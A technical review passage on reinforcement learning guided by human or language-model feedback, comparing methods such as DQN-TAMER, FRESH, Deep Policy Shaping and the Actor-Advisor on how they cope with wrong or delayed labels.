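A table of action values becomes impractical when the learner's input is screen images from a game, because the same image may never appear twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the values with a neural network instead, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. A second network can generalise in the same way from a person's labels, including mistaken ones.

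In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) extended Action Biasing to neural networks. One network learns Q from the task's reward, another learns Ĥ from the labels, and the learner takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q and Ĥ. The weight on Ĥ shrinks by 0.01% at each step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

The researchers tested it in an eight-by-eight maze and a small taxi-driving game. A simulated trainer marked a move "right" if it reduced the distance in squares to the current target, ignoring walls. The trainer could therefore mark a necessary detour as "wrong". In some tests the labels were also late or often missing, or stopped after 30 attempts. In the tests with delays, 60% of labels arrived one step late and 10% two steps late.

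In the maze, Reward Shaping did better than a DQN without feedback when the labels arrived without delay. When they were delayed, it did only about as well as that DQN, because 70% of the labels changed the reward for a later move than the one the trainer had judged. DQN-TAMER did best throughout and kept improving after the labels stopped. But it also spread each label over recent moves to allow for the delay, which the Reward Shaping learner did not do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding labels to the reward.

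These tests never flipped labels at random. Flipped labels did occur in a demonstration by Arakawa and colleagues, in which a small robot car learned to get through a maze from a person's facial expressions. A camera program labelled the car's actions "right" when the person looked happy and "wrong" when they looked angry, sad or similar, and it gave the opposite label about 15% of the time. The car still learned well, but there was no car learning without the labels for comparison, so we don't know how much they helped.

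According to the 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, the distance rule used in the simulations may not represent real people. Human feedback tends to be too positive, depends on what the learner is currently doing and changes over time.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used Reward Shaping in two Atari video games, Bowling and Skiing. A human operator watched recordings of the learner's play and marked moves and situations as "good", "bad" or "not sure". Ten copies of the final part of a neural network each learned from a different random sample of these labels. The learner received a bonus of 0.2 for the move that the copies together predicted to be best, and 0.1 for reaching a situation they predicted to be good, provided their predictions agreed closely enough. These bonuses didn't fade during training.

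The learner averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21% more than a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. Each result is the average of five runs with separately collected labels. The best published Bowling score for an unassisted learner of the same type was 70.5. Xiao and colleagues took that figure from earlier work instead of running the baseline themselves, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

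However, the loops recurred early in training, when the network had seen too few varied labels. The bonuses could distract the learner from its goal and make it go round in circles. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to cancel the bonuses whenever the screen hardly changed between steps, and this worked in their two games. They also suggest turning the network's predictions into a potential, which would in principle prevent the problem.

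Nobody deliberately corrupted the labels in this study. Requiring the ten copies to agree helped in Bowling, where a learner with a single copy scored below the human expert and varied more between runs. But agreement shows only the network's confidence in its prediction of what the operator would say. If the operator approves of the same bad move every time, the copies will agree, and the learner will get the bonus for it.

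Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) ran the most direct test of wrong labels with neural networks in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, is a neural-network version of Advise with fading influence. They compared it with DQN-TAMER and a DQN without feedback on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. A trained DQN supplied the labels, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of them at random.

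They tried 100 random combinations of settings and averaged the results, because a designer has little chance to tune a learner when the labels come from a real person. The table shows the difference in total performance over the learning curve, relative to the DQN without feedback.

| Correct labels | DQN-TAMER (Action Biasing) | Deep Policy Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +5% | +16% |
| 75% | +1% | +4% |
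| 60% | −6% | −2% |

Only the 16% gain and the 6% loss are statistically significant. Action Biasing therefore showed both failures in a larger learner, gaining almost nothing when 75% of the labels were correct and doing harm when 60% were. The loss is modest, and a smaller weight on the labels might have prevented it. The comparison favoured Deep Policy Shaping, because Wei and colleagues gave it the true value of C but did not adjust DQN-TAMER in a similar way. Even with this advantage, Deep Policy Shaping had no clear benefit at 60%. Wei and colleagues left tests with the wrong C for future work.

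Many newer learners use policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly instead of estimating action values. The learning rule assumes that the learner draws its actions from its own probabilities, and learning can diverge if an adviser changes those probabilities afterwards. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) solved this by multiplying the learner's probabilities by the adviser's inside the network, so the rule accounts for the advice.

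Their mathematics also shows that if the advice allows only one action in a state, the update there is exactly zero. This suits a safety rule that must always hold, such as one that stops a robot from driving off a table. But if the advice is wrong, the learner gets no correction from that state. Under Control Sharing, the learner would at least find out how much reward the bad action brings.

### Recent advice and language models as advisers

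Wrong advice can still make learning worse in recent systems. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that found nearly optimal policies for the platform game Kangaroo without help, but learned much less well when given the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". The rule applies to every ladder, including those where the learner should do something else. This was a general rule given in advance, so the result isn't a direct test of labels on single moves.

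*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses policy shaping to steer a learner's exploration with human guidance. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) compares three weights for feedback decoded from people's brain activity. The largest weight gave the best performance late in training, although the best choice may depend on how reliably the program decodes the signals. This is the same tuning problem as before, except that decoding can add mistakes of its own.

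A large language model can also give the feedback instead of a person. It doesn't get bored, but each answer takes time and costs money, and its mistakes may not be random. If its answers rely on a wrong version of a game's rules, asking it again may produce the same bad advice. Averaging the answers would then make the learner more confident without making the advice more accurate.

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2013 comparison with a language model as the trainer. Such a study would have to measure how often the model's advice is wrong and compare each method with an unassisted learner. The closest work is on policy shaping. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024) accounts for the model's uncertainty when guiding a learner, and *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement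 Learning* (2026) applies the idea to tasks with sparse rewards.

An estimate of the model's uncertainty could serve the same purpose as C in Advise, and it could vary from state to state. It is useful only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. The 2026 paper cites research that found language models to be overconfident. Using an overconfident model's estimate without correcting it would be like setting C too high.

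*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving the language model less influence by estimating whether its advice is likely to improve the next decision before requesting it. The program may not need advice in a new situation if every plausible set of action values ranks the same action highest. If it does ask for advice, it can still reject a recommended action that fails a safety check.

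*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds a language model's suggestions to what the learner observes, and the learner uses the task's reward to learn whether to follow them. The paper argues that wrong guidance does more damage when it changes the reward or controls actions directly. It reports significantly faster learning, but when Knox and Stone tried a similar idea in 2010, the learner did worse than one without feedback.
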